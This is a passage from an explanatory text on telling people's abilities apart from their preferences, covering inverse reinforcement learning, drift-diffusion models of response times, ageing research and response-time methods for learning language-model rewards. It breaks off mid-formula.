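The person in the last row has excellent eyesight, a very slow hand and little interest in being right. An observer who forgot about the delay would choose the first row and conclude that Ella sees 20% more slowly and cares 25% more about accuracy than she really does. More trials of the same kind would not help tell the rows apart, but a third measurement would, such as her time under another payoff or a deadline.

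### Caring more or choosing more carefully

The same kind of trade-off appears in the Boltzmann formula, which contains the inverse temperature $\beta$ and the values $Q$ only as the product $\beta Q$. Doubling every reward doubles every value, so halving $\beta$ at the same time leaves the policy unchanged. The frequency of mistakes therefore determines the scale of the reward only if $\beta$ is known.

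Suppose two people each choose the better of two plans 88% of the time. One is careful ($\beta = 2$) and values the better plan at 1 more than the alternative. The other is careless ($\beta = 1$) and values it at 2 more. If the better plan came with a bonus worth 1 to each of them, the careful person would choose it 98% of the time and the careless person 95%. Fixing $\beta$ at 1 for everybody, a common convention, only hides the problem, because a careless person then appears to care little which plan they get.

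The ambiguity grows if carefulness varies from one situation to another. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) models both the reward and the inverse temperature $\beta$ as weighted sums of state features. The probability of a route depends on the product of the two sums at each step. If both use the same features, swapping the two sets of weights leaves every probability unchanged, so observed routes can't be used to tell which set describes what a person values and which describes where they are skilled. Lerner suggests observing several people who share a goal but differ in skill. That prevents the swap, although doubling the shared reward and halving everyone's $\beta$ still leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lerner designed experiments on this but did not complete them.

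### False beliefs and odd preferences

A person can also be limited by what they know. Suppose someone can click a near target, which they always hit and value at 1, or a far target, which they hit 40% of the time. From their choices, the observer works out that trying for the far target is worth 1.2 to them. They may value hitting it at 3 and know their chances, since $0.4 \times 3 = 1.2$. Or they may value it at 1.5 and believe they hit it 80% of the time, since $0.8 \times 1.5 = 1.2$. Showing them their real hit rate would make them switch to the near target in the second case but not in the first.

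This confound is general. The formula that gave the reward in terms of the policy becomes

$$r(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a|s) + V(s) - \gamma \hat E[V(s')\,|\,s,a],$$

where $\hat E$ is the average according to the person's own beliefs about where actions lead. Whatever beliefs we put in, the formula returns a reward that reproduces the behaviour perfectly. Dev, who rests his hand on a mouse between targets, had a reward of 0.39 for letting go. If he wrongly believes that his attempts to let go fail half the time, the same record gives a reward of $\log 0.2 + 2 - 0.9 \times 1 = -0.51$. His apparent liking for letting go has become a dislike, and nothing in his behaviour has changed.

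Measuring the real dynamics does not settle the matter, because the person acts on the believed ones.

### Estimating reward and beliefs together

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, put everything into one likelihood. For each step of the record, the logarithm of the likelihood has two terms:

$$\log \pi_{w,\hat p}(a_t|s_t) + \log p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t).$$

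The chosen action depends on the reward weights $w$ and the believed dynamics $\hat p$, and the next state depends on that action and the real dynamics $p$. Their algorithm adjusts all three at once to make the record as probable as possible.

In the experiment, a simulated agent crosses a landscape taken from a satellite image. Its moves succeed 80% of the time on open ground and 30% in forest, so its detours around the forest contain information about how unreliable movement is there, even in parts it never enters. With few demonstrations, the joint method estimated both the dynamics and the agent's policy more accurately than methods that fixed their estimate of the dynamics first. But Herman and colleagues assumed in this test that the agent's beliefs were true ($\hat p = p$), so every observed movement was also evidence about those beliefs. The test does not cover the harder case without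 that assumption, where only the agent's choices bear on its beliefs and the same choices have to determine the reward.

*A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes how fitting reward and believed dynamics together can go wrong. To explain an action, the algorithm raises the reward for that action and changes the believed dynamics so that the action seems to lead to a good outcome. Both changes improve the fit, so unless something else constrains the beliefs, the result cannot distinguish a truly high reward from false optimism about what the action will do.

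A milder form of the problem remains even when the model has few parameters. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, simulated an animal that moves between two boxes in which food appears and disappears. Coloured lights give it hints, and pressing a button to open a box has a cost of 0.3, where food is worth 1. The animal has somewhat wrong beliefs about how often food comes and goes. After 5,000 steps, the fitted model overestimated how often the animal expected food to appear and underestimated how often it expected food to vanish. A higher estimated cost of pressing the button offset these errors, so an animal simulated from the estimates pressed, travelled and waited almost exactly as the original did. Wu and colleagues expect more data to reduce the error, which would make this a case of practical non-identifiability.

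Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, fit a person's beliefs and reward separately. They first watch the person perform tasks with known rewards, and fit only the beliefs. Then they hold the beliefs fixed and infer the reward in new tasks.

One known task is not enough to identify what a person believes the buttons do. If the observer sees the person heading for a single target, a belief that every button leads straight to that target explains whatever they press. With many targets, the same belief about a button has to fit how the person uses it for all of them. In a simulation by Reddy and colleagues, on a 7-by-7 grid with 49 possible targets, the estimated beliefs became more accurate as the number of tasks grew. They also tried restricting beliefs to outcomes that some real action could produce, as if the person had merely mixed up the buttons. This restriction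 helped when the simulated person confused the buttons in the same way everywhere, but had mixed effects when the confusion varied from place to place. In another simulation, the person steered an object as if inertia did not exist, and the method recovered that belief.

They also compared their two-stage method with a version of Herman's method that fits reward and beliefs together. When the simulated person's beliefs were wrong, the joint version recovered rewards better than random but much worse than the two-stage method did.

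Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game where the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They crashed often, and their fitted beliefs matched a game slower than the real one. The researchers used these beliefs to build an assistant. For each key press, it computed where the player expected the lander to go and took the action that would bring the lander closest to that point. With this help, the players landed significantly more often and crashed less. Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

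This is good evidence that the fitted model is useful, but weaker evidence that it describes beliefs. The assistant cut the lander's average speed by 30%, and a slower game might also help a player who understood the physics perfectly but had slow reactions. Reddy and colleagues mention that people may know the real dynamics and still plan with a simpler version because the full calculation is too demanding. The method also assumes that players wanted what the game rewards, including gentle descents, so a player who enjoyed coming in fast could look like one who underestimated gravity.

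### Why behaviour alone cannot choose the split

All these methods assume a particular form for the person's limits. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes an agent by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which can be any rule that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's rationality, biases and mistakes. A pair $(p, R)$ fits the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

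If the agent's limits are also unknown, any reward can be paired with a planner that produces the agent's policy $\pi$, because the planner could be one that outputs $\pi$ whatever reward it receives. Watching the agent in more situations does not help, because this result holds even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

Three such pairs are easy to build from any policy. In Ella's case they would be:

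- An indifferent planner that always outputs $\pi$, with a reward of zero everywhere. Ella looks for 0.805 seconds out of pure habit and wants nothing.
- A greedy planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever Ella does and 0 for anything else. Ella is flawless, and looking for 0.805 seconds is what she wants.
- A planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever Ella does and 0 for anything else. Ella hates what she does and unfailingly does it.

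A fourth construction starts from a sensible pair and reverses both halves. Ella now wants wrong answers and long waits, but her planning works against what she wants, so she gives quick and mostly correct answers. A machine that acted on this reward would do the worst it could for her. More generally, whatever the machine does, some reward in the allowed range that is consistent with the record makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

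The theorem concerns how a policy divides into planner and reward, and it takes the workings of the environment as given. It is therefore a weaker objection to inferring limits that show up in results. Ella's 10% error rate after 0.805 seconds of looking proves that she can see at least that well, whatever her planner and reward. She could see better and be holding back. With $k = 4$ she would know the right side 98% of the time, and by deliberately choosing the other side on one trial in twelve she would produce the same 10%. Good performance therefore puts a lower limit on her ability without any assumption about her planner, but an upper limit requires the assumption that she was trying.

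### Why simplicity does not help

One could object that the absurd explanations are contrived and that the observer should prefer the simplest pair that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea with Kolmogorov complexity, which measures an object's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Applying the planner to the reward produces the policy, so the shortest program for any pair that fits cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The absurd pairs take only a few more lines than the policy. For the indifferent planner, the program is the policy plus an instruction to ignore the reward. For the greedy planner, it is a search for the largest number plus a rule that compares each action with the policy. These pairs are therefore always within a small constant of the simplest possible explanation. The reversed pair is almost the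 same length as the sensible one because it adds only two minus signs.

Program length depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the true pair has the code "0" and every other pair has an enormously long code. The theorem therefore assumes a language that can express operations such as "ignore the input" or "reverse the sign" briefly. This assumption seems fair, though there is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language.

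Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. They argue that it would have to specify every human bias in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine, and that people disagree about what counts as rational. They do not prove the conjecture, and it looks doubtful in the timed-choice model. The shortest program for Ella's looking times under all possible payoffs is probably the one that maximises her expected reward with $k = 2$. If so, the sensible pair is about as complex as the policy, and therefore about as complex as the absurd pairs.

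If the explanations really are tied, simplicity still can't decide between them. But the theorem ignores differences up to a constant, and those differences can matter under a prior based on program length. Such a prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so a difference of 20 bits gives odds of about a million to one. A simplicity prior might therefore favour the sensible pair, but whether it did would depend on details of the programming language that have nothing to do with Ella.

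Other definitions of simplicity do not obviously do better. Counting running time as well does not penalise the indifferent planner, since it runs as fast as the policy. Limiting only the reward's complexity favours a reward of zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity favours the greedy planner. Requiring planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three standard pairs, but a planner that is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the other half could still meet the requirement.

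We then have to assume something about people that does not come from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and point out that people must already share some, since they often agree about who is being irrational. In one of their examples, a poker player, Alice, calls a bet with a very strong hand against a confident opponent, Bob. She may want the money and believe the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he holds one of the rare hands that beat hers. We could find out by watching her when she knows Bob's cards, but only if we assume that she wants the same thing then and pursues it competently.

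### Tasks with known rewards

One way to supply such an assumption is to observe the person in some tasks where the reward is known, as Reddy and colleagues did. This makes the parameters identifiable in the timed choice with a motor delay. If Ella's stated payoffs make $\rho = 5$ and she accepts them as her own, her 10% error rate gives $k = 2$, and her total time of 1.005 seconds then gives $m = 0.2$. Suppose she takes 1.2 seconds in a second task where her preference is unknown. After subtracting the 0.2-second delay, she must have looked for 1 second, which is the best time if $\rho = 7.4$. These values also imply a 7% error rate, so her actual error rate is a check on the estimate.

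The calculation works only if $k$ and $m$ stay the same between tasks. In the general case, the observer must similarly assume that people plan in much the same way from one task to the next, because a planner could behave sensibly for every reward in the known tasks and absurdly for all others.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how well this works when the planner is learned from data. They simulated twelve kinds of people crossing 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly. Others looked only a few steps ahead, were tempted by small rewards nearby or misjudged the risk of slipping. Half of the twelve also chose with Boltzmann noise. A neural network served as the planner, taking a grid and a reward and producing a policy.

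In one version, Shah and colleagues trained the network on 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards and used it to infer the rewards behind another 1,000. An optimal planner acting on the inferred rewards would earn, on average, 89.5% of the maximum true reward. The figure was 79.7% for a network trained to imitate a Boltzmann-rational agent and 67.0% for one trained to imitate an optimal agent.

Another version assumed that people are close to optimal instead of relying on known rewards. The researchers first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted it together with the rewards, which gave 86.4%. When they fitted both from scratch, the result fell to 2.6%.

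The fit from scratch nevertheless predicted behaviour best. On new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72% of the optimal agent's actions, compared with 64% for the version that started near optimality. The inferred rewards worked well with the planner learned alongside them but were nearly useless without it. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice, and it shows that a model can predict behaviour well without correctly separating the rewards from the planner.

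Learning the planner also introduced error, since the network only approximates planning. For the optimal agent, a model that planned exactly earned 98.1%, while the network trained on known rewards earned 86.9%. But when the same agent's choices were noisy, the exact model earned only 8.7%.

### Restricting the kinds of limits

The observer can assume that the person's limits belong to a small family, such as the one described by the single number $k$ in the timed choice, instead of learning an arbitrary planner. Computational rationality is an assumption of this kind. It rules out the indifferent planner and the perverse ones, which do not pursue the agent's rewards. To rule out the greedy planner with a reward for looking for exactly 0.805 seconds, the observer must also restrict the reward to sensible features, such as correct answers and seconds.

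An observer who assumes the wrong family of limits will infer the wrong reward. Shah and colleagues give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, works through several nights and still misses the deadline. The true explanation is that people underestimate how long work takes. An observer who considered only a bias towards immediate rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing at night.

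If the family is right, limits can even make the reward easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes an agent next to a dangerous hole with rewards on either side. A rational agent moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are, so an observer learns nothing about them from its behaviour. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer can tell which one it prefers. But the observer has to know that the agent is optimistic, or it will seem to the observer that the agent doesn't mind falling in.

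### Assuming only that the agent is nearly optimal

The observer may know roughly how well someone performs without knowing why they fall short. In that case, the observer can infer only a set of possible rewards, those under which the person's behaviour comes within some amount $\epsilon$ of the best possible.

The set can be wide even for a small $\epsilon$. Suppose we know that Ella's perceptual speed is 2 and that she looked for 0.805 seconds. If she chose the best time, $\rho$ is 5. If we assume only that her choice loses her at most 2% of the value of a correct answer, $\rho$ could be anywhere from about 3 to 11.4. Looking for slightly more or less than the best time loses very little, so an almost optimal person can have quite different preferences from an exactly optimal person who looks for the same time. Reducing $\epsilon$ to 0.5% narrows the range to between 3.8 and 7.1.

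Observing other people can narrow the range of $\rho$ further if they have the same reward. Suppose a second person with the same perceptual speed and preference looks for 1.2 seconds and is also within 2% of the best. That rules out any $\rho$ below 5.3, so the two records together leave a range from 5.3 to 11.4. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) studies the general case where the observer sees an optimal agent and several worse ones whose shortfalls are known. The additional agents can shrink the set of possible rewards considerably, but estimating the set takes more data than with one agent.

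Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) do not use the optimal agent in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. They build the set of rewards for each demonstrator and keep the rewards that belong to all the sets. The rewards must be non-negative and add up to 1, because otherwise halving every reward would halve every shortfall and the bounds would exclude nothing.

Each new demonstrator either shrinks the set or leaves it unchanged. Kim and colleagues prove that the set must shrink if the new demonstrator spends enough time on combinations of state and action that the others have not tried. If the earlier demonstrators have tried 100 combinations, and the new one spends 30% of the time on others, then any bound below $0.3/100 = 0.003$ is tight enough to guarantee that the set shrinks. This condition is sufficient but not necessary.

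They also prove that demonstrators can jointly determine the rewards that make the best policy optimal, even if none of them comes close to that policy. They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one shortcut and walked past the rest. They measured how far the truly best behaviour falls short under the inferred reward, so a perfect answer scores zero. The score was 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with twenty. A standard maximum-entropy method improved only from 0.564 to 0.550, because it assigns high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, and most of them missed most of the shortcuts.

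This approach rules out the reversed reward, because a person who wanted wrong answers and long waits would be performing far worse than any reasonable bound allows. It does not rule out a constant reward. From the rewards that remain, Kim and colleagues choose the one that most favours the demonstrators over a deliberately poor policy, such as acting at random. The method narrows down what people want but does not show whether each shortfall came from their eyes, their hands or their planning.

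The observer needs bounds on the shortfall, but the shortfall is defined by the reward that the observer is trying to find. When no bounds are available, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them gradually while checking how well the results hold up. Tightening them too far removes the true reward from the set. If Ella's real $\rho$ were 12, her shortfall from looking for 0.805 seconds would be 2.2% of the value of a correct answer, so a declared bound of 2% would rule out her actual preference.

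## Choosing what to record: choices, errors and response times

An observer who records only which option people choose cannot tell a careful person from one with strong preferences. Also recording when they choose helps, and it takes almost no extra work. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) notes that even experiments that aren't about response times usually produce the time stamps needed to calculate them.

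In the timed-choice model, a person decides in advance how long to look. The drift-diffusion model instead has the person stop when the evidence is strong enough, so response times vary from trial to trial. Psychologists have used this model to explain quick decisions between two options since Roger Ratcliff introduced it to psychology in 1978.

### From evidence to a decision

Suppose Grace watches a cloud of dots and has to say whether most of them are moving left or right. The model describes each answer in four steps:

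1. Grace starts with a running total of evidence, which is zero.
2. Each instant adds evidence for the correct answer at an average rate $v$, called the drift, plus random noise. If she never stopped, the total after $t$ seconds would average $vt$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{t}$.
3. She decides when the total first reaches a boundary. If it reaches $+a$ she gives the correct answer, and if it reaches $-a$ she gives the wrong one.
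4. The clock records this decision time plus a non-decision time $T_0$, which covers taking in the picture and pressing the key.

The probability of a correct answer and the mean decision time are

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2va}}, \qquad \bar t = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(va).$$

With $v = a = 1$, Grace is right 88% of the time and takes 0.76 seconds on average to decide. Doubling either the drift or the boundary would raise her accuracy to 98%, because accuracy depends only on the product $va$. But the mean decision time would fall to 0.48 seconds with the higher drift and rise to 1.93 seconds with the wider boundary. Accuracy and decision time together therefore determine both parameters:

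$$v = \sqrt{\frac{L\,(2P-1)}{2\,\bar t}}, \qquad a = \sqrt{\frac{L\,\bar t}{2\,(2P-1)}}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

The clock does not show the decision time separately from $T_0$, so the observer again has three unknowns and two averages. This time the spread of the response times supplies the missing measurement. A constant $T_0$ delays every answer equally and leaves the spread unchanged, while the variance of the decision time is

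$$\frac{a}{v^3}\left[\tanh(va) - \frac{va}{\cosh^2(va)}\right].$$

If Grace's non-decision time is 0.3 seconds, her mean response time is 1.06 seconds. Every row of this table has that mean and 88% accuracy, but the standard deviations differ widely.

| Drift $v$ | Boundary $a$ | Non-decision time $T_0$ | Standard deviation of response times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1.18 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
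| 2 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.15 |

An experimenter should therefore keep the time of every trial, since a log of averages cannot distinguish these rows.

The size of the noise, $\sigma$, must still be fixed by convention, because the predictions depend only on $v/\sigma$ and $a/\sigma$. Doubling the drift, the boundary and the noise together leaves the predicted choices and response times unchanged. For this reason, Bian, Wang and Guo (2026), in *Shared Hidden-factor Information Framework for Multiple Behavioral Tasks*, follow the common practice of setting the noise to 1.

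The convention affects comparisons between people. Suppose Hugo has the same drift and boundary as Grace but twice the noise. With the noise fixed at 1, his fitted values are $v = 0.5$ and $a = 0.5$. He appears half as cautious as Grace, although they differ only in how noisy their evidence is.

### What the drift measures

Drift is easiest to read as ability when everyone sees the same stimuli and wants to answer correctly. It also depends on how easy the stimuli are, and in a choice between two snacks it depends on how much more the person likes one than the other. Bian and colleagues write the drift in one of their tasks as

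$$v = c\,(Q_1 - Q_0),$$

where $Q_1$ and $Q_0$ are the expected rewards of the two options and $c$ is the person's sensitivity to the difference. Bian and colleagues can estimate $c$ because their task pays rewards that they record, and they compute the $Q$ values from those.

Substituting this drift into the formula for $P$ gives the Boltzmann formula with an inverse temperature of $2ac$. So a person can choose consistently because they wait for more evidence or because they are more sensitive to the difference in value. Response times separate the boundary from the drift, but not sensitivity from the difference in value.

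Drift also depends on whether the person is trying. In the same task, people judge whether a cartoon face has a short or a long mouth, and correct answers earn money more often for one length than for the other. Bian and colleagues assume that a person switches between an engaged state and a lapsed state, in which the drift is zero and the person guesses. They found that people with major depression were less engaged than healthy controls. An observer using a model without lapses would average the two states and conclude that these people take in evidence slowly. Even with lapses in the model, the observer does not learn whether a person could not concentrate or did not care to.

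### What the boundary measures

A person with a wide boundary waits for more evidence, so psychologists call a wide boundary caution. The boundary is part of the person's policy, and the best policy depends on ability as well as preference, so a wide boundary does not by itself show that the person prefers accuracy to speed.

In 2006, Bogacz, Brown and colleagues proved that some trade-off between speed and accuracy always maximises the reward rate, meaning the number of correct answers per unit of time. If each trial takes $D$ seconds on top of the decision, this rate is $P/(D + \bar t)$. Setting its derivative to zero shows that the best boundary satisfies

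$$e^{2va} - 1 = 2v\,(vD - a).$$

With $D = 2$ seconds, the solutions are:

| Drift $v$ | Best boundary $a$ | Correct answers | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 61% | 0.19 s |
| 1 | 0.65 | 79% | 0.37 s |
| 2 | 0.67 | 93% | 0.29 s |
| 4 | 0.51 | 98% | 0.12 s |

As in the timed-choice model, someone who sees badly should decide quickly. Someone who sees very well can also use a narrow boundary, because noise rarely misleads them. All four people want the same thing, but an observer who took the boundary as a sign of preference would conclude that they value accuracy differently.

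Grace's boundary of 1 is wider than the 0.65 that would give her the most correct answers per second. One explanation is that she dislikes errors. A boundary of 1 is best for her if she dislikes an error 0.64 times as much as she values a correct answer. For a person with a drift of 2, the same boundary would be best if they disliked an error twice as much as they valued a correct answer. So the observer needs to know the drift to infer preference from the boundary.

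Grace may also have missed the best boundary. Her reward rate is only about 4% lower than it could be, and she might not notice so small a loss.

### Why older people answer more slowly

Research on ageing is the largest test of this way of dividing up response times. Older adults are slower than young adults in most simple timed tasks. The drift-diffusion model allows three explanations: older adults may think more slowly, as many psychologists have inferred, they may wait for more evidence, or they may take longer to see the stimulus and press the key.

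Ratcliff's group has tested these explanations on many tasks. In *Aging and individual differences in rapid two-choice decisions*, Ratcliff, Thapar and McKoon (2006) gave each participant four tasks: detecting signals, telling letters apart, judging brightness and recognising items from memory. They fitted the model to each person's data on each task, and it matched both accuracy and the distribution of response times well.

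The pattern varies with the task. In *A Diffusion Model Analysis of the Effects of Aging on Letter Discrimination* (Thapar, Ratcliff and McKoon, 2003), people aged 60 to 75 were generally slower and less accurate than young adults at telling letters apart. When people of the same age had to say whether a string of letters was a word, they were slower but more accurate than young adults. In the model fitted to the word task, their non-decision time was 80 to 100 milliseconds longer and their boundaries were wider, but their drift was not significantly different.

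*Age differences in diffusion model parameters* (Theisen, Lerche and colleagues, 2020) combined 25 samples with 1,503 participants in total. The average age was 21 in the young groups and 70 in the older groups. The table gives the difference between old and young in within-group standard deviations.

| Parameter | Older minus younger |
|---|---|
| Non-decision time | +1.67 |
| Boundary | +0.73 |
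| Drift, perceptual tasks | −0.61 |
| Drift, memory tasks | −0.33 |
| Drift, word recognition | +0.62 |

Older people had longer non-decision times and wider boundaries across tasks, but the age difference in drift changed sign between tasks. Older people may recognise words faster because they have had more practice at reading, which would make drift a measure of task-specific skill more than of general mental speed. Theisen and colleagues also found signs of publication bias for all three parameters, and results varied widely between studies, even within one type of task.

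Comparing 20-year-olds with 70-year-olds does not show when the changes happen. Von Krause, Radev and Voss (2022), in *Mental speed is high until age 60*, analysed data from 1,185,882 people aged 10 to 80 who had taken an online test of racial attitudes. Each person used two keys to sort words and pictures into categories, with 60 trials in each of two conditions. They treated the test as an ordinary two-choice task. Conventional Bayesian fitting would have taken far too long, so they trained neural networks on simulated data to do the fitting.

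In the harder condition, average response times were shortest at about age 19 and then rose by 6 milliseconds a year until about 62. The drift increased until about 30, stayed roughly level until 60 and then fell. The distance between the boundaries, $2a$, was smallest at about 18 and then grew by 0.011 a year until 65. Non-decision time rose by 2 milliseconds a year from age 15.

According to the formula for mean decision time, the widening boundary adds about 4 milliseconds a year at the average drift and boundary for this condition. Non-decision time adds another 2 milliseconds a year, which accounts for the full 6. On this account, a person of 60 takes about a quarter of a second longer than a person of 20, with roughly two thirds of the difference due to greater caution and one third to slower seeing and moving.

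The large sample makes these averages precise, but the interpretation could still be wrong. The study did not follow anyone over time, so people of 30 and 60 may differ because they grew up in different decades. Medical Xpress (2022) quotes outside researchers who objected that the study used a single task and could not separate normal ageing after 60 from early Alzheimer's disease. Von Krause and colleagues acknowledge that drift in this task also reflects how strongly a person associates the categories, an attitude that has little to do with speed.

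The study also excluded 78,720 people who made no errors, because the model needed a separate non-decision time for errors. Cautious people are more likely to make no errors. If older people were excluded for this reason more often than younger people, the study underestimates how much caution grows with age.

*Do Non-Decision Times Mediate the Association between Age and Intelligence* combines drift rates from many tasks and finds that they rise until about age 30, then decline steadily until about 60. The level stretch in the larger study conflicts with this decline. This paper is the better guide to general mental speed because it covers a range of tasks, although its age trends came from exploratory analyses.

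Among older adults, further slowing with age seems to come less from caution. *Age-related processes impacting cognitive processing speed across an older adult cohort* reports three tasks with 162 to 193 people each. Non-decision time increased with age in all three, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.39. Drift fell with age in the emotion-recognition and memory tasks, with correlations just under −0.2. The boundary clearly widened only in the emotion-recognition task, and the increase was slight.

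### Is the caution a choice?

If older people's caution is a choice, they should be able to change it. Ohio State University's *Elderly can be as fast as young in some brain tasks* describes an experiment in which the gap in response times between older adults and college students shrank significantly when researchers encouraged the older adults to answer faster. Practice can have a similar effect. *Integrating computational modeling, neuroimaging, and neuromodulation to decompose perceptual decision-making*, a review of work on ageing, cites a study in which older people's boundaries narrowed with practice until they were close to those of the young.

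At least part of the slowing is therefore not a fixed limit. Older people's boundaries tend to be much wider than the ones that would maximise their reward rate, while young adults' boundaries are closer to the best setting. Older people may mind errors more, as Grace might, but this does not follow from the slowing. They may also be worse at finding the best boundary, or they may keep a habit that serves them well outside the laboratory, where a wrong answer often does more harm than a second's delay.

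The choice of model also affects which parameters appear to change. Theisen and colleagues describe a project in which several teams analysed the same experiments. Telling participants to be fast or accurate should change only their caution. Teams using the drift-diffusion model often found a change in non-decision time as well, while teams using a rival model, the linear ballistic accumulator, often found a change in drift. In both cases, part of a change in participants' goals appeared as a change in their ability.

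### Learning preferences from choices and times

Developers of language models face a similar problem when they learn a reward from human judgements. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The usual method fits a reward to these choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Boltzmann formula for two options. If the annotators decide as in the drift-diffusion model, their choices determine only the product of boundary and drift.

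Response times seem to offer the missing information, because people decide faster when they have a strong preference, so *ResponseRank* (2025) uses them as a signal of preference strength. But an annotator may answer fast because they are careless or read quickly, so any such method needs an assumption about decision boundaries and non-decision times.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, fix the boundaries at $\pm\tfrac12$ for everyone and leave out non-decision time. Score each choice as $+1$ for the first option and $-1$ for the second, and let $v$ be the difference in reward between them. Then

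$$\frac{\text{mean choice}}{\text{mean time}} = \frac{v}{a},$$

so with $a = \tfrac12$ the reward difference is half this ratio.

If everyone has the same boundary but it is not $\tfrac12$, all the estimates are off by the same factor and comparisons remain valid. Comparisons can mislead when people differ in caution. Suppose two annotators both prefer the first answer with $v = 1$, but one has a boundary of 1 and the other a boundary of 0.5. The ratio is 1 for the cautious annotator and 2 for the hasty one, so the cautious one appears to have half as strong a preference. Choices alone make the cautious annotator's preference look stronger, since that annotator picks the first answer 88% of the time and the hasty one 73%. With enough answers from each person, an observer could combine the ratio with the choice frequencies and find that $v = 1$ for both.

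Ignoring the non-decision time makes strong and weak preferences look closer in strength than they are. Suppose two pairs of answers have reward differences of 1 and 3, the boundary is 1, and reading and clicking take 0.3 seconds. The stronger preference then appears only 2.2 times as strong as the weaker one, instead of 3 times. Annotators need much longer than 0.3 seconds to read two answers from a language model, so the distortion could be far larger.

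Sun and colleagues use the ratio to help a neural network predict the choices of new people from a few examples. In data from 42 people choosing between pairs of foods, 16 examples from each new group of people gave an accuracy of 70.5% with response times and 63.1% without. They also prove that a simple network given only choices can fail on new people even with unlimited examples. This limit is specific to the network they analysed, because unlimited choices from one person do determine that person's reward weights if the boundary is fixed and the options vary enough.

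Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, study a harder case in which annotators are anonymous, have different preferences and may each make only one choice. The goal is to estimate the average preference, but estimates based on choices alone can get even its direction wrong. Suppose everyone has a boundary of 1, a third of the annotators favour answer A with a drift of 2, and the rest favour answer B with a drift of 0.75. The average drift favours A by 0.17, but annotators choose A only 45% of the time. Response times can correct this error because stronger preferences lead to faster decisions. Those who favour A take 0.48 seconds on average, and the others take 0.85.

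Their method weights each choice by a function of its response time, so that the average of the weighted choices equals the average drift. The function depends on the boundary, which they estimate mainly from the fastest responses. They prove that the estimates approach the true values as the number of choices grows, and they extend the method to allow for a constant non-decision time.

They tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment now and ten dollars later. The target was the average of weights fitted to each person separately. On a scale where 1 means two sets of weights point in exactly the same direction, the method reached about 0.998, while a standard fit to the pooled choices stayed at about 0.993 to 0.994. The gain is small, and the comparison covers only the relative sizes of the weights, because the target came from choices alone and so had no meaningful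 scale.

The proof assumes that all annotators share one boundary. Echenique and colleagues show that when boundaries differ, the estimated boundary approaches the lowest one in the group, because the least cautious people answer fastest. Suppose 99% of annotators have a boundary of 1, the other 1% have a boundary of 0.5, and everyone's drift is 1. With unlimited data, the estimates would converge to a boundary of 0.5 and an average drift of about an eighth of the true value.

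Echenique and colleagues suggest estimating a separate boundary for each group of annotators who share an observable feature, such as their task or interface. This does not help when caution varies within a group. Estimating a boundary for each annotator would require repeated answers from the same person, and anonymous data sets do not show which answers came from the same person.

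## Choosing conditions that separate ability from preference

In the timed choice, Ella takes 1.005 seconds in total and makes errors 10% of the time. Many combinations of perceptual speed $k$, preference $\rho$ and motor delay $m$ fit these results. Changing the task can narrow them down, provided Ella tries fully in every condition.

### Raising the payoff

Suppose the experimenter doubles the value of a correct answer, which doubles $\rho$. The best looking time rises from $\ln(k\rho/2)/k$ to $\ln(k\rho)/k$, a difference of $\ln 2/k$. The motor delay adds the same amount to both totals, so it drops out. If $k = 2$, Ella slows by 0.35 seconds whatever her motor delay. The combinations that fitted her first record now make different predictions:

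| Perceptual speed $k$ | Preference $\rho$ | Motor delay $m$ | Extra time at double payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.60 | 6.24 | 0 | 0.43 s |
| 2 | 5 | 0.200 | 0.35 s |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0.602 | 0.17 s |
| 16 | 0.625 | 0.904 | 0.04 s |

The error rate falls to 5% in every row, so only the change in time tells the rows apart.

Doubling the payment may not double $\rho$, though, because Ella may also like being right for its own sake. If that is worth as much to her as the original payment, doubling the payment raises $\rho$ only from 5 to 7.5, and she slows by 0.20 seconds. An observer who expected a change of $\ln 2/k$ would conclude that $k = 3.4$. The error rates reveal the mistake, because they fall to 6.7% instead of 5%. Both records lie on the same error curve, so

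$$k = \frac{\ln(E_1/E_2)}{T_2 - T_1},$$

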